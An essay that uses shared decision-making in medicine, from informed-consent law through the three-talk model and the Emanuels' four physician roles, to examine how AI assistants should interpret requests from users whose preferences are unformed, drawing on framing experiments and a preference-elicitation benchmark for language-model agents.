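# Shared decision-making in medicine as a model for how AI assistants interpret what users want

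## What shared decision-making is, and the problem assistants have in common with doctors

In shared decision-making, a clinician and patient exchange information and values and choose a medical treatment together. It sits between two simpler arrangements, one where the doctor decides and the patient goes along, and one where the patient decides and the doctor carries out the order. Policy-makers and professional associations support it, and some countries have written it into law. But it is still uncommon in clinics, as Elwyn, Gulbrandsen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Shared Decision-Making. A Primer for Clinicians*.

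Patients often arrive without a settled view of which treatment they want. Someone who has just learned she has cancer does not yet have a preference between two operations that are new to her, and what the doctor tells her will help form one. People who use AI assistants (general-purpose systems, built on large language models, that answer and act on requests) can be in a similar position, usually with less at stake. They may ask for something before they have worked out what they want, and the assistant still has to respond.

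### From consent to shared decisions

Shared decision-making grew out of the law on consent. Under English and American common law, a doctor who touched a patient without permission committed battery. For the permission to count, the patient needed to know little more than the name of the procedure. In the Schloendorff case of 1914, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that every adult of sound mind has a right to decide what happens to his own body, and lawyers have quoted him ever since. But the case did not address what a patient needs to know to use that right, and the court awarded no damages.

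A California court introduced the phrase "informed consent" in the 1957 Salgo case. The doctrine added a new duty to disclose to the old duty to get permission, and the Kansas Supreme Court developed it further in 1960. Courts then disagreed about whether doctors should disclose what doctors customarily disclose or whatever would be material to the patient's decision. Three prominent rulings in 1972 favoured the patient-based standard, but the trend did not last. Ten years later, 26 US states measured disclosure by professional custom and only 9 by the needs of the patient.

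Those figures come from the President's Commission's *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report the US Congress had ordered on the ethics and law of informed consent. After a quarter-century of argument about disclosure, the Commission asked 800 physicians and 1,250 members of the public an open question about what informed consent meant. Most physicians (59%) mentioned telling patients about their condition and treatment. Only 14% mentioned alternative treatments, and only 9% connected the term with the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Among members of the public who had an answer, 44% said it meant the patient agreed to treatment, often adding that this meant letting the doctor do whatever was necessary or best.

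The Commission held instead that ethically valid consent is a process of shared decision-making based on mutual respect and participation, and that reciting a form full of risks is not enough. It rejected both "medical paternalism", where the doctor decides in the patient's medical interest, and "patient sovereignty", where the doctor supplies information and technical skill and tries not to influence the decision. It admitted that both were caricatures, and ethicists later sorted the doctor's possible roles into four models. In the Commission's view, the doctor knows the diagnosis, the prognosis and what treatment can do, and so will usually lead the conversation, while the patient is better placed to judge how the illness and its treatments would affect her life, given her goals.

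A patient could not demand treatment that fell outside acceptable practice or violated the professional's deeply held moral beliefs. She could, however, ask a doctor she had long trusted to go ahead as he thought best. The Commission called this a high ideal, and its own evidence shows that practice often fell short of it. Doctors and patients who answered the survey reported plenty of sharing, but the researchers it sent into hospitals rarely saw any. Those researchers worked mainly in teaching hospitals, where patients see many doctors and each may assume that another has discussed the decision with the patient. The amount of sharing in American medicine as a whole was therefore probably somewhere between what the survey and the hospital researchers found.

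Who had the idea first is a small point of disagreement. Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Decision Making*, date the earliest mention to the Commission's report, whereas the 2025 primer credits the ethicist Robert Veatch, who wrote in the 1970s. Either way, the term stayed vague for years. Charles, Gafni and Whelan (1997), in *Shared decision-making in the medical encounter*, complained about exactly that and proposed four characteristics:

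1. At least two people take part, the physician and the patient.
2. Both share information.
3. Both take steps to build a consensus about the preferred treatment.
4. They reach an agreement on the treatment to implement.

The definition was developed for potentially life-threatening illness with several treatments available, different possible outcomes and a lot of uncertainty. It is stricter than it looks. A doctor who explains everything clearly and then leaves the patient to choose has met the second condition but not the third. The same is true of a doctor who listens sympathetically and then announces the plan.

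The fourth condition has not held up as well. Elwyn and colleagues, writing in 2025 with contributors from 13 countries, welcome consensus but argue that it need not be the goal. They add that decisions often involve relatives and several clinicians and take more than one conversation. Many patients are also frightened or deferential, and would rather have guidance than a say in the decision.

### Decisions that turn on what the patient values

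Some medical decisions leave little for the doctor and patient to decide together. Surgeons repair a broken hip because the patient is in pain and wants it fixed, and there is no real alternative. Other decisions are preference-sensitive, meaning that there is more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on what the person values.

The standard example comes from *Preference-sensitive care*, a briefing by the Dartmouth Atlas Project, a research group that maps how medical practice varies across the United States. A woman with early-stage breast cancer can usually choose between mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, and lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour. Clinical trials have found that survival is about the same, but the other consequences differ. Mastectomy means losing the breast and perhaps having reconstructive surgery or wearing a prosthesis. Lumpectomy can mean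 radiation or chemotherapy, and living with the risk that the cancer comes back locally and needs another operation. Which of these a woman would mind more depends on her own preferences, and clinical trials can't settle that.

Her answer has not always decided the matter. The Dartmouth Atlas Project looked at women on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, in 1992–93. It found that 48% of those with early breast cancer around Elyria, Ohio, had breast-sparing surgery, compared with under 12% around Columbus, in the same state, and 1% around Rapid City, South Dakota. Regional rates alone cannot prove why, since women in different places might want different things, but it is hard to believe that their preferences differ by a factor of nearly fifty. An investigative reporter who went to Rapid City found that one surgeon did virtually all the breast cancer operations there,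 strongly favoured mastectomy, and did not offer patients lumpectomy.

In the reporter's account, those women could agree to the operation and sign the form without ever learning that there was a choice to make. The account doesn't describe any surgeon overruling a patient's stated wish.

### How a clinician shares a decision: the three-talk model

A doctor with a full waiting room can't tell from principles of this kind what to do next. In their 2012 paper, Elwyn and colleagues tried to fix that by breaking the consultation into three kinds of talk. Elwyn, Durand and colleagues revised the scheme in *A three-talk model for shared decision making* (2017), after consulting on it for a year. Each step comes with a suggested line for the clinician to say.

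**Team talk** comes first. The clinician tells the patient that there is a choice, offers support in making it, and asks about her goals. The suggested opening is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best". In the 2012 version this step was called "choice talk", and it was mainly meant to ensure that patients knew reasonable options existed. One of the experts consulted on the revision objected that the new draft had lost the essential point that there is a decision to be made, and the point was restored. In the field, "choice awareness" means that the patient knows there is a choice to make and that her view bears on it.

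The doctor offers support because choice can be unwelcome. Some patients who hear that there are options worry that the doctor will leave them alone with the problem. The 2025 primer warns that others conclude the doctor does not know the answer or is dodging responsibility for it. It advises doctors to explain that they are asking because a sensible plan depends on how the patient thinks and feels.

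In **option talk**, the clinician compares the alternatives, including the harms and benefits of each and how likely they are. The woman with breast cancer learns that survival is about equal with either operation, and what each would leave her with. Doctors often forget to mention the option of doing nothing, or of waiting.

In **decision talk**, the clinician asks the patient what matters most to her in this decision and helps her move from an initial preference to an informed one. An initial preference may be only a reaction to the word "cancer" (get it all out, now), and it may change once she compares the options. The clinician's experience still guides the conversation, and the two of them then make a decision or postpone it.

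Elwyn and colleagues number the steps but do not insist on the order. If a patient says in decision talk that she dreads daily trips for radiation, the clinician has a reason to go back and compare the options again. The process can spread over several visits. The clinician is supposed to listen closely throughout, which Elwyn and colleagues had taken for granted until peer reviewers' comments led them to add it to the model.

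The evidence for the model comes from consultation, so it mostly shows that people in the field find the model clear. Of 316 doctors surveyed at the last stage, 67% agreed that it was easy to understand and 59% that it could help in clinical practice. Patients had little input, as only 7 of the 153 people who described themselves in the earlier, wider survey gave "patient" as their role. The 2017 study did not test whether patients make better decisions when their doctors follow the three steps.

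Clinicians can use a patient decision aid during option talk. This is a leaflet, video or program that sets out the options for a health decision and helps the patient work out what matters to her. Patients can also take one home and go through it with their families. Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (2013) state in *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* that an aid does not advise people to choose one option over another or replace the conversation with a practitioner. A brochure that urges men over fifty to get a prostate test is therefore not a decision aid, even if it is accurate. The collaboration's quality standards exist largely to keep bias out of these tools. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) updated the standards in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*.

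A decision aid can change what people choose without recommending anything. In the early 1990s, two American group practices, in Denver and Seattle, gave men with enlarged prostates an aid that compared surgery with watchful waiting. According to the Dartmouth Atlas Project, the rate of prostate surgery among the practices' members then fell by 40%, while the rate at a comparison site in Tacoma did not change. With so few sites, local factors may have contributed to the drop. But if the aid caused even part of it, some men had been having operations they would have turned down if someone had explained the alternative.

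Volk and colleagues write that these tools help patients "construct, clarify, and communicate" their values. Clarifying and communicating would be enough if every patient arrived with her values already formed. The word "construct" allows for patients who have yet to form theirs, and these patients most resemble the user in the following example.

### The job offer

A user pastes a job offer into an assistant and writes "help me reply to this". She has not decided whether to accept, negotiate, ask for time or decline. She may not even have noticed this, because she was thinking only about the need to reply.

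Her request has at least four readings, or things she could reasonably mean by it. Suppose the assistant picks the first and writes an acceptance. The letter is warm and professional, thanks the hiring manager by name, and confirms the salary and start date. The user had been vaguely wondering whether the salary was a bit low, but now she has a finished acceptance and no drafts of the other three letters. She can send it with a click, while negotiating would take another request, a figure she hasn't worked out and some nerve. Nothing in the letter shows that she had a choice, so she changes a word or two and sends it, giving up most of her bargaining power.

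Nobody deceived her, and she could have deleted the draft. If a friend asks the following week, she may sincerely say that she wanted the job on those terms, and perhaps she did. But she had not decided that when she typed the request, and the assistant's guess about the word "reply" settled it.

Interpretive authority is the power to decide what another person's unclear wishes or words mean, and so what is done about them. It is separate from the right to the final say. The user keeps the final say over her letter, just as a patient in Rapid City could refuse an operation. But the surgeon there still held interpretive authority, because when a patient came in wanting her cancer treated, the surgeon in effect took that as a request for a mastectomy. A person can hold this power without being given it and without noticing.

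The comparison between medicine and assistants then runs as follows.

| In the clinic | With an assistant | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | The user | The person with the job offer |
| The clinician | The assistant | The system that drafts the reply |
| The treatment options | The readings of the request | Write to accept, to negotiate, to ask for time, or to decline |

The third row matches treatment options, which are things that can happen to the patient, with readings, which are things the user's words could mean. In the job-offer case the two correspond, because each reading leads to a letter that carries out one of the user's choices. Many requests don't have this structure. If the same user had pasted in a finished acceptance letter and asked the assistant to correct the spelling, the request would resemble the broken hip, because there would be one reasonable reading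 and it wouldn't depend on her values. The comparison covers requests with several reasonable readings, where the best one depends on what the user cares about and she may not have worked that out yet.

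## What it means for a preference to be unformed

Patients often say some version of "I don't know" when a doctor asks which treatment they would like. The user with the job offer might say the same if the assistant asked what kind of reply she wanted. People say it for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different kind of help.

### Four conditions that sound alike

Sometimes a person has made up her mind but hasn't said so. A woman with early breast cancer may want to keep her breast but not say it because she thinks the surgeon will find that vain. A user may have decided to turn down a job offer and left that out of her message to an AI assistant. In both cases, a simple question is enough to find out what she wants.

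In other cases, a person has a preference but has not applied it to the decision at hand. A violinist knows how much she needs the feeling in her fingertips. If she doesn't know that one of the chemotherapy drugs on offer can numb them, asking which drug she prefers won't bring out that need. A user who collects her son at five every day may have missed that the job includes evening shifts. Asking what she wants the letter to do won't reveal the conflict, so someone has to point it out.

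She may also have two clear preferences that no single option satisfies. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 family-practice patients on what would matter to them in end-of-life care. Living as long as possible got a median rating of 10 out of 10, and so did being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Seriously ill patients may have to give up some of one to get the other. The user with the job offer might want to earn the higher salary and to live near her parents, but the job is in another city. More facts about the salary won't help her much. She needs to work out how much of each she would give up for the other.

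Sometimes a person has no preference yet. A patient who had never thought about breast reconstruction before this week has no view on it, not even a hidden one. A student with her first job offer may understand the difference between more salary and more shares in the company, and still not lean either way. Only these two people have an unformed preference in the strict sense. They need time, examples, and perhaps a values clarification method, which is medicine's term for an exercise that helps people work out what matters to them. They also depend the most on whoever is helping, because they may come to want whatever they hear first.

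Mistaking one condition for another does some harm. A patient who has no preference may invent one to be polite when a doctor questions her, and the doctor will write it down. If a user made her decision last week and an assistant takes her through all the options again, it wastes her time and disregards her decision. A person can also be in different conditions about different parts of the same decision.

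It is also easy to confuse an unformed preference with indifference. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, November 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, separates the two. It calls a request "underconstrained" if any reasonable way of filling in the details would satisfy the user, "underexpressed" if she has a specific answer in mind that she has not conveyed, and "indeterminate" if she has no answer yet but would accept some possibilities and reject others once she saw them. The user with the job offer probably doesn't mind whether her letter ends with "Kind regards" or "Best wishes", so the assistant can pick one. But she would mind whether the letter accepted the job as soon as she noticed what it said.

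According to the same review, the conditions are hard to tell apart from outside because a system's follow-up questions may help one user state a preference and another discover one, and the two conversations can look identical.

### Evidence that people build preferences while answering

Researchers who measured preferences used to assume that people had them and that careful questions would reveal them without changing them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein called this assumption an "article of faith" in *Knowing What You Want* (1980).

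The best-known medical evidence against it is an experiment on lung cancer treatment. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read the treatments' results as numbers of survivors, and others read the same results as numbers of deaths.

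| Out of 100 people | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Live through the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |
| *The same results as deaths* | | |
| Die during or just after treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dead by the end of one year | 32 | 23 |
| Dead by the end of five years | 66 | 78 |

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) report that 18% of the 247 people who read survival rates chose radiation over surgery, against 44% of the 336 who read death rates. The two versions were equivalent, since anyone can convert one into the other by subtracting from 100. They argue that radiation's advantage, removing the immediate risk of the operation, seems larger when described as cutting the risk of death from 10% to 0% than as raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The effect was at least as large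 among experienced physicians as among patients.

The respondents were only imagining cancer, and the experiment compared groups who read different versions, so it doesn't show any individual changing her mind. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in 100 would choose differently depending on the wording. The other 74 could have chosen the same treatment either way. So the wording settled the choice for a sizeable minority, but the experiment cannot show that nobody had a preference beforehand.

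Preferences can also depend on the type of question, even when the description stays the same. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews a long line of experiments on this, including one on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Players there considered pairs of bets like this one, with each chip worth 25 cents:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
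- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. The experimenters then asked the players for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amount of money at stake, while a choice draws attention to the odds.

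Economists did not like this result because their theories assume that people have a consistent order of preference. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit it, but the reversals persisted even after they allowed for 13 possible flaws. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People rarely choose a cancer operation or a job under those conditions, and Slovic lists both surgical treatments and jobs among the decisions where people tend to build their preferences on the spot.

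An assistant could plausibly cause the same kind of reversal. It could reasonably ask a user either "Do you want this job?" or "What is the lowest salary you would accept?", but the second question draws her attention to money. She might answer the first with a doubtful no because of the commute, then answer the second with a figure below what the company has offered.

Slovic describes a 1991 argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that the usual rationale for shared decision-making fails if patients construct their preferences while the doctor is informing them and framing the options. In that case, the doctor is helping to form the patient's preferences as well as supplying the facts. MacLean wanted doctors to do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple guidelines for it.

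*The Association Between Patient-Reported Outcome Measurement Scores and Preference for Specific Interventions* found that patients wanted fewer tests and treatments after seeing a physician than before. The physicians may have shaped what these patients wanted. Or perhaps the patients had wanted to avoid pointless procedures all along and learned which ones were pointless.

### The case for stable values

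The second explanation belongs to an opposing view, on which people hold a fairly small number of stable values and work out from them what they want in a particular case. The violinist is then typical, because she already had the relevant value and lacked only a fact. Some medical ethicists distinguish values from preferences in this way. *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research* describes a person's values as at least minimally consistent, stable and her own, and her preferences as rankings of the features of particular options that change as she learns more.

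Marketing researchers have debated the same point. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that work on constructed preferences may have overcorrected, and that people have inherent preferences, or dispositions, in nearly all areas. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) defends construction, replying that its theories never ruled out stable preferences and that the idea of an "inherent" preference was unclear.

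In their strong forms, the two views predict different things. If people derive choices from stable values, wording effects are mistakes, and they should shrink once a person sees both versions and thinks them over. People's stated values should also predict their choices. If people build the preference while answering, careful thought won't necessarily remove the effect of the wording they saw first. A patient who first read about survivors could think hard and end up firmly in favour of surgery, even though she would have favoured radiation just as firmly if she had first read about deaths.

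Tversky and Kahneman's own experiments provide some evidence for stable values. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so they would have been $10 better off either way. When the researchers presented the options already combined, people invariably chose the better one. They had preferred more money to less all along but had failed to apply that preference to the separate choices.

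But preferring more money to less is about as simple as a value gets. In the lung cancer choice, a patient has to weigh the risk of dying now against the chance of being alive in five years, and arithmetic can't settle that. She could see that the two versions of the choice are identical and still not know what she wants.

The survey of family-practice patients is also weak evidence against stable values. Some of the patients' ratings of what mattered to them were barely related to the treatment they expected to want, but ratings can't explain why people choose differently when most of them give the same statement the highest score.

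Fischhoff (2005) seems about right that people articulate specific values from more general, basic ones, although his 1991 paper is a standard citation for constructed preferences. Basic values can be stable yet leave many specific choices open. A woman may have known since she was twenty that she wants to be independent and still not know whether to ask for another £3,000.

### CoPref: a user who learns what she wants

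Tests of AI systems have mostly assumed a user who knows what she wants and can say so when asked. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, June 2026) instead proposes CoPref, a model of a user whose preferences develop during the conversation. Its example is someone shopping for hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, which affects the terrain a boot can safely handle. She can't answer a question about it, so a system that only asks questions will never find out what she needs.

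The model works in five steps.

1. The items on offer vary along a set of features, F, such as price, width and lug depth.
2. The user has a target item in mind. For each feature, the value she prefers is the value the target has.
3. She is aware of only some of these preferences. The features she has an opinion on at turn t make up her preference state, Sₜ, which is a subset of F. An expert user would have Sₜ = F from the start, whereas a CoPref user begins with only a few features.
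4. The agent (the AI system she is talking to) sends a message. If it brings up a feature in a way that suits that feature, the feature joins her preference state and stays there.
5. At the end she judges the agent's recommendations using only the features in her final preference state.

The right approach to a feature depends on its type. Saracay and colleagues borrow three types from information economics, the study of what buyers know about the things they buy.

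| Type of feature | What the user needs first | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Search, such as price or size | Nothing, because she already knows what she prefers | A question (an example or an explanation also works) |
| Experience, such as whether a film builds its tension slowly | To react to real items | An example |
| Credence, such as viscose or lyocell fabric | Some technical knowledge | An explanation |

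In a study to check that real people behave like this, 25 participants imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, they could answer a question, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help on at least one feature. The same feature could be easy for one person and technical for another, and gender was the only one that everybody treated the same way. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

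Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as unlocked if the participant then wrote anything in the preference box. McNeil's respondents could all choose a treatment too, but the wording determined many of their choices. A fairer test would have asked some participants the same question again without showing them anything, and asked everyone again a week later. Saracay's study does show that people often can't answer a direct question about what they want, but that they know whether they would like an example or an explanation.

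Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents shop for simulated users who follow the CoPref model. It has 100 users for each of three catalogues (clothes, films and books). The agent can talk to the user for up to five turns before it searches the catalogue and recommends five items. It succeeds if the user picks her target.

They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None scored above 56% in any catalogue when it had to talk to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 27.6% under that condition, and 94.3% when it had the user's full preferences from the start.

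The models had most of their trouble in the conversations with users. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions alone could bring out all of a user's preferences, and 27.7% when some features needed an example or an explanation. None of the five models explained a technical feature without being asked, although their instructions included a summary of the theory. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said clearly. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of example items with complete ones.

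OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the scores are already dated. The simulated users are also odd in places. Saracay and colleagues sorted features into types using purchase records, which made the author's name a credence feature for all 100 readers in the book catalogue. A simulated reader therefore can't say whose novels she likes until the agent has explained authors to her. Real bookshop customers don't need that explanation, so the agents' low scores on books (20% at best) are hard to interpret.

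### When there is no target to find

The main objection to CoPref concerns the second step, because the user's target item is fixed before the conversation starts. In CoShop, that item is the last thing a real person bought or rated highly, and it determines all the user's preferences. The agent can reveal those preferences quickly, slowly or not at all, but it can't change them. Saracay and colleagues say that users construct their preferences, but the users in their model only discover preferences that were already set.

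This leaves out much of what makes unformed preferences difficult. McNeil's result could not happen to a CoPref user, because two accurate descriptions of the same treatment would unlock the same preference. Nor could she be torn between salary and family, since one item satisfies all her wishes. She is always either in the violinist's position or has a preference she hasn't stated. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are less stable than the ones in their model, but the fixed target is useful because it gives them a right answer to score against. An agent that can't help a user discover a preference she already has will probably also struggle with a user who has none.

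With real people, it can be impossible to tell whether someone has discovered a preference or created it. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) gave 16 writers sliders for qualities, such as warmth, that varied across a model's drafts. The writers valued the sliders, but 15 of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. They may have always wanted a warmer letter and lacked the word for it, or they may have wanted one because there was a slider for it.

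Suppose no fact about the user with the job offer settles whether she wants to negotiate. An assistant's interpretation of her request can still be wrong if it contradicts a belief or preference she does have. If she has said she can't move house, a letter accepting a job in another city is a mistake. But ruling out such readings may still leave several quite different letters, none of which is the one she "really" wanted.

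When a user had no earlier preference, her approval afterwards is a poor guide to whether she was helped, so other measures are needed. Ram and colleagues point out that when a user picks from options a system generated, a different set of options would have produced a different intent. They also warn that users can come to believe a system's suggestion was their own idea. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people who had made a choice came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So a user who is happy with her acceptance letter might have been just as happy with one asking for more money.

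Some researchers judge the process of eliciting a preference rather than the result. Slovic, drawing on the decision analyst Philippe Delquié, writes that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome". Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, compare measuring such preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and propose a "building code" for it. A building code rules out some bad houses without specifying which house to build. Similarly, an assistant that mentions only the first option it thought of has done a bad job, even if the user likes the result.

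An interpretation can also be right or wrong about whether the user has decided, and this is probably the most useful standard for an assistant. When the user typed her request, she had not decided how to answer, so "She wants to accept" was false even if she would have accepted in the end. An assistant could have recognized that she was undecided without knowing anything about a target.

### Tentative wishes and settled intentions

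Ram and colleagues reviewed AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and found that few distinguish a user's desires from their intentions. They borrow the terms from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A desire is one influence on what a person does, which she can weigh against others. An intention settles what she will do, and she does not keep reconsidering it. A system that recognised the difference could set a desire aside or satisfy it in part, but would try to carry out an intention.

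The vast majority of the systems did not make this distinction and acted on anything the user communicated. Ram and colleagues found so little material that, in this part of their taxonomy, they describe what the two categories would mean instead of listing the methods systems use, as they do elsewhere. They worked from published descriptions, mostly of research prototypes, so commercial assistants may do better or worse. Still, many of these systems were designed for people whose goals were incomplete or changing, so one would expect their designers to care about the distinction.

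Ram and colleagues suggest that an assistant could offer a preview or a suggestion when the user is weakly committed, and go ahead when she is strongly committed. They distinguish her commitment from the system's confidence about what she means. When a user writes "I suppose I'll take it", an assistant can be quite sure that she is leaning towards the job, but she may only be trying the idea out. A draft acceptance might help her think, provided the assistant labels it as a draft and mentions that she could also negotiate. If she writes "I'm taking it, please tell them today", the assistant should write the acceptance letter.

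## Who may say what a person's values are: four models of the doctor's role

Deciding that someone's wish is only tentative means interpreting what she wants. Doctors do this all the time, but medical ethicists disagree about how far doctors should go. Much of the debate still uses the scheme in *Four models of the physician-patient relationship*, which the American physicians and ethicists Ezekiel Emanuel and Linda Emanuel published in the medical journal JAMA in 1992. The President's Commission had already contrasted a doctor who decides for the patient with one who only informs her. The Emanuels kept both roles and added two in which the doctor helps the patient work out what she values.

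| Model | The doctor's task | The patient's values | What autonomy means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | To act as a guardian, choosing the best treatment and giving the patient the information that will bring her to agree | Objective and shared, so the doctor can tell what is best for her without asking much | Agreeing to the doctor's decision, now or later |
| Informative | To act as a technical expert, giving her the relevant facts and carrying out her choice | Fixed, and known to her | Control over the decision |
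| Interpretive | To act as a counsellor, helping her see what she values and which treatment fits | Unclear to her, or in conflict | Understanding herself |
| Deliberative | To act as a friend or teacher, discussing which health-related values are worth having and recommending a treatment | Open to change through discussion | Developing as a moral person |

An interpretive doctor tries to find out what the patient cares about and does not judge it. A deliberative doctor may tell her that she ought to care about something more than she does. The Emanuels limited this to values connected with her illness and its treatment. They allowed the doctor to use only persuasion, and the patient still makes the decision.

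### One patient, four doctors

The Emanuels applied the models to a single case. A 43-year-old woman who has not reached menopause has found a lump in her breast. It is a 3.5-centimetre cancer, sensitive to oestrogen, and tests show no sign that it has spread. She has recently divorced and gone back to work as a legal aide to support herself. The Emanuels wrote a speech for each kind of doctor, based on the medicine of 1992.

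The paternalistic doctor tells a patient with breast cancer that she should have a lumpectomy with radiation, because it gives the same chance of survival as a mastectomy and a better cosmetic result. He has already asked the radiation specialist to come and see her. He says she should have chemotherapy too, because a few months of hardship are worth the chance of extra years without cancer.

The informative doctor gives her the same survival figures and adds that, without radiation, the cancer comes back in the breast in 30% to 40% of women who have a lumpectomy. The doctor also tells her that studies of chemotherapy for women like her have had conflicting results, and that she could join a trial. The doctor then offers to answer questions and says nothing more.

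The interpretive doctor gives her much the same information, talks with her for a while, and then describes what she seems to want, which is to fight the cancer while keeping a healthy self-image and time outside the hospital. He thinks radiation fits those goals but months of chemotherapy don't, given how much else in her life is new. He asks whether he has understood her and suggests that they talk again in a few days.

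The deliberative doctor recommends that the patient have radiation and join a chemotherapy trial. In the trial she would get excellent care and help women who get breast cancer in future, as women in earlier trials have helped her.

So the same woman, with the same test results, leaves one office expecting chemotherapy, another expecting to avoid it, and a third with advice to join a trial. The Emanuels invented the speeches to illustrate their models, so this isn't evidence of how real doctors behave. But none of the three doctors who suggested a plan based it on the medical facts alone.

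### The case against the informative doctor

The informative doctor looks like the safest of the four, since he keeps his opinions to himself. The Emanuels thought this role cold, and they also had a philosophical argument against it:

1. An informative doctor respects a patient's autonomy by giving her the facts and doing what she chooses.
2. That is enough only if she already knows what she values, and her values are fixed.
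3. People are often unsure what they want. They can also examine a desire and decide they would rather not have it, like a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't.
4. Being able to examine and change one's desires is part of being autonomous.
5. People often do this by talking with others who know them well.
6. So a doctor who supplies only facts leaves out part of what the patient's autonomy requires.

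The third step is well supported. McNeil's respondents chose differently between surgery and radiation depending on the wording, so not all of them had fixed preferences and lacked only the facts. In *What is Clinical Medicine?* (2025), the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe adds that patients can make choices that frustrate their own values, and that doctors can't avoid making value judgements.

The step from the fifth premise to the conclusion is weaker. Even if the patient needs someone to help her think about what she wants, that person could be her sister. Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, object that all four models concentrate on the consulting room and may ignore the people outside it who help a patient apply her values. A defender of the informative doctor could therefore accept the first five premises and tell the patient to discuss the facts with her family.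 This is reasonable advice if she has a relative who can help, but it is much less useful if she has nobody to ask.

### The case for the deliberative doctor

The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model. Their main argument relies on a demanding idea of autonomy, in which a person examines her values, decides whether they deserve to guide her, and acts on the ones she endorses. An informative doctor doesn't help her do this. An interpretive doctor can help her see that she puts her appearance ahead of a small gain in survival, but can't ask whether she should. Only the deliberative doctor can raise that question, so on this view he does the most for her autonomy.

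They added that people think a good doctor cares enough to make a recommendation and argue for it. Doctors already urge smokers to quit, and few people think they should only help smokers clarify how much they enjoy smoking.

The Emanuels anticipated several objections. One was that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against everything else in life. Another was that if doctors promote their own ranking, a patient's care will depend on which doctor she happens to see. The Emanuels replied that patients consider a doctor's values when choosing a doctor, as when a pregnant woman picks an obstetrician. That reply works for patients who have a choice, but the women in Rapid City had none because one surgeon dominated there.

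Another objection is that patients come for treatment and did not ask to discuss their values. The smoking example is a fair answer, but an easy case, because most smokers already value their health. The breast cancer speech is harder to defend because the deliberative doctor appeals to altruism towards future patients, which is admirable but only loosely related to health. Ben-Moshe wants doctor and patient to deliberate as equals, with the doctor having authority about health-related values and the patient about her own. It isn't obvious which of them would have authority about altruism.

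The deliberative role could also turn back into paternalism. The Emanuels answered that persuading someone is different from imposing a decision on her. Quenum (2026) finds this boundary less secure in *Whose voice is heard?*, a review of how professionals help psychiatric patients write instructions for a future crisis. A patient may agree to include a treatment without being convinced that it is right for her. In Quenum's terms, she has then handed her decision-making authority to someone who had authority only about the facts. Quenum also points out that the Emanuels' ideas came out of a seminar, and that it is unclear whether any patients helped to define this ideal.

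### Interpreting someone who can't correct you

Interpretive doctors try only to understand patients, not to persuade them, but the Emanuels warned that those with little time and limited skill at this kind of conversation may impose their own values "under the guise of articulating the patient's values". They may do so without noticing, and patients who are overwhelmed and unsure of their views may accept the result too easily.

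Their own case shows how this could happen. The interpretive doctor links the woman's recent upheavals to a wish to avoid months of chemotherapy. Another doctor could conclude from the same divorce and new job that a woman who now depends entirely on her own earnings would want every treatment that might stop the cancer returning. Both accounts are sympathetic and fit the case description.

Quenum gives a similar example from psychiatry. A woman says work matters a great deal to her. Her clinician could avoid drugs that would stop her getting up in the morning, so that she can keep working. Or the clinician could suggest sick leave at the first sign of trouble, so that her colleagues never see her symptoms. Either plan would respect what she said.

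The interpretive doctor asks the patient whether he has understood her. This is a good check if she already knows what she wants, because she can compare his account with her own view and correct him, but such a patient needs little interpreting. A patient with no view yet needs far more, and she has little to compare his account with. She may agree because the account is plausible, because a doctor gave it, or because she is relieved that somebody has an answer. A doctor who relies on this check therefore has the most authority to interpret a patient's values when she is least able to dispute his account.

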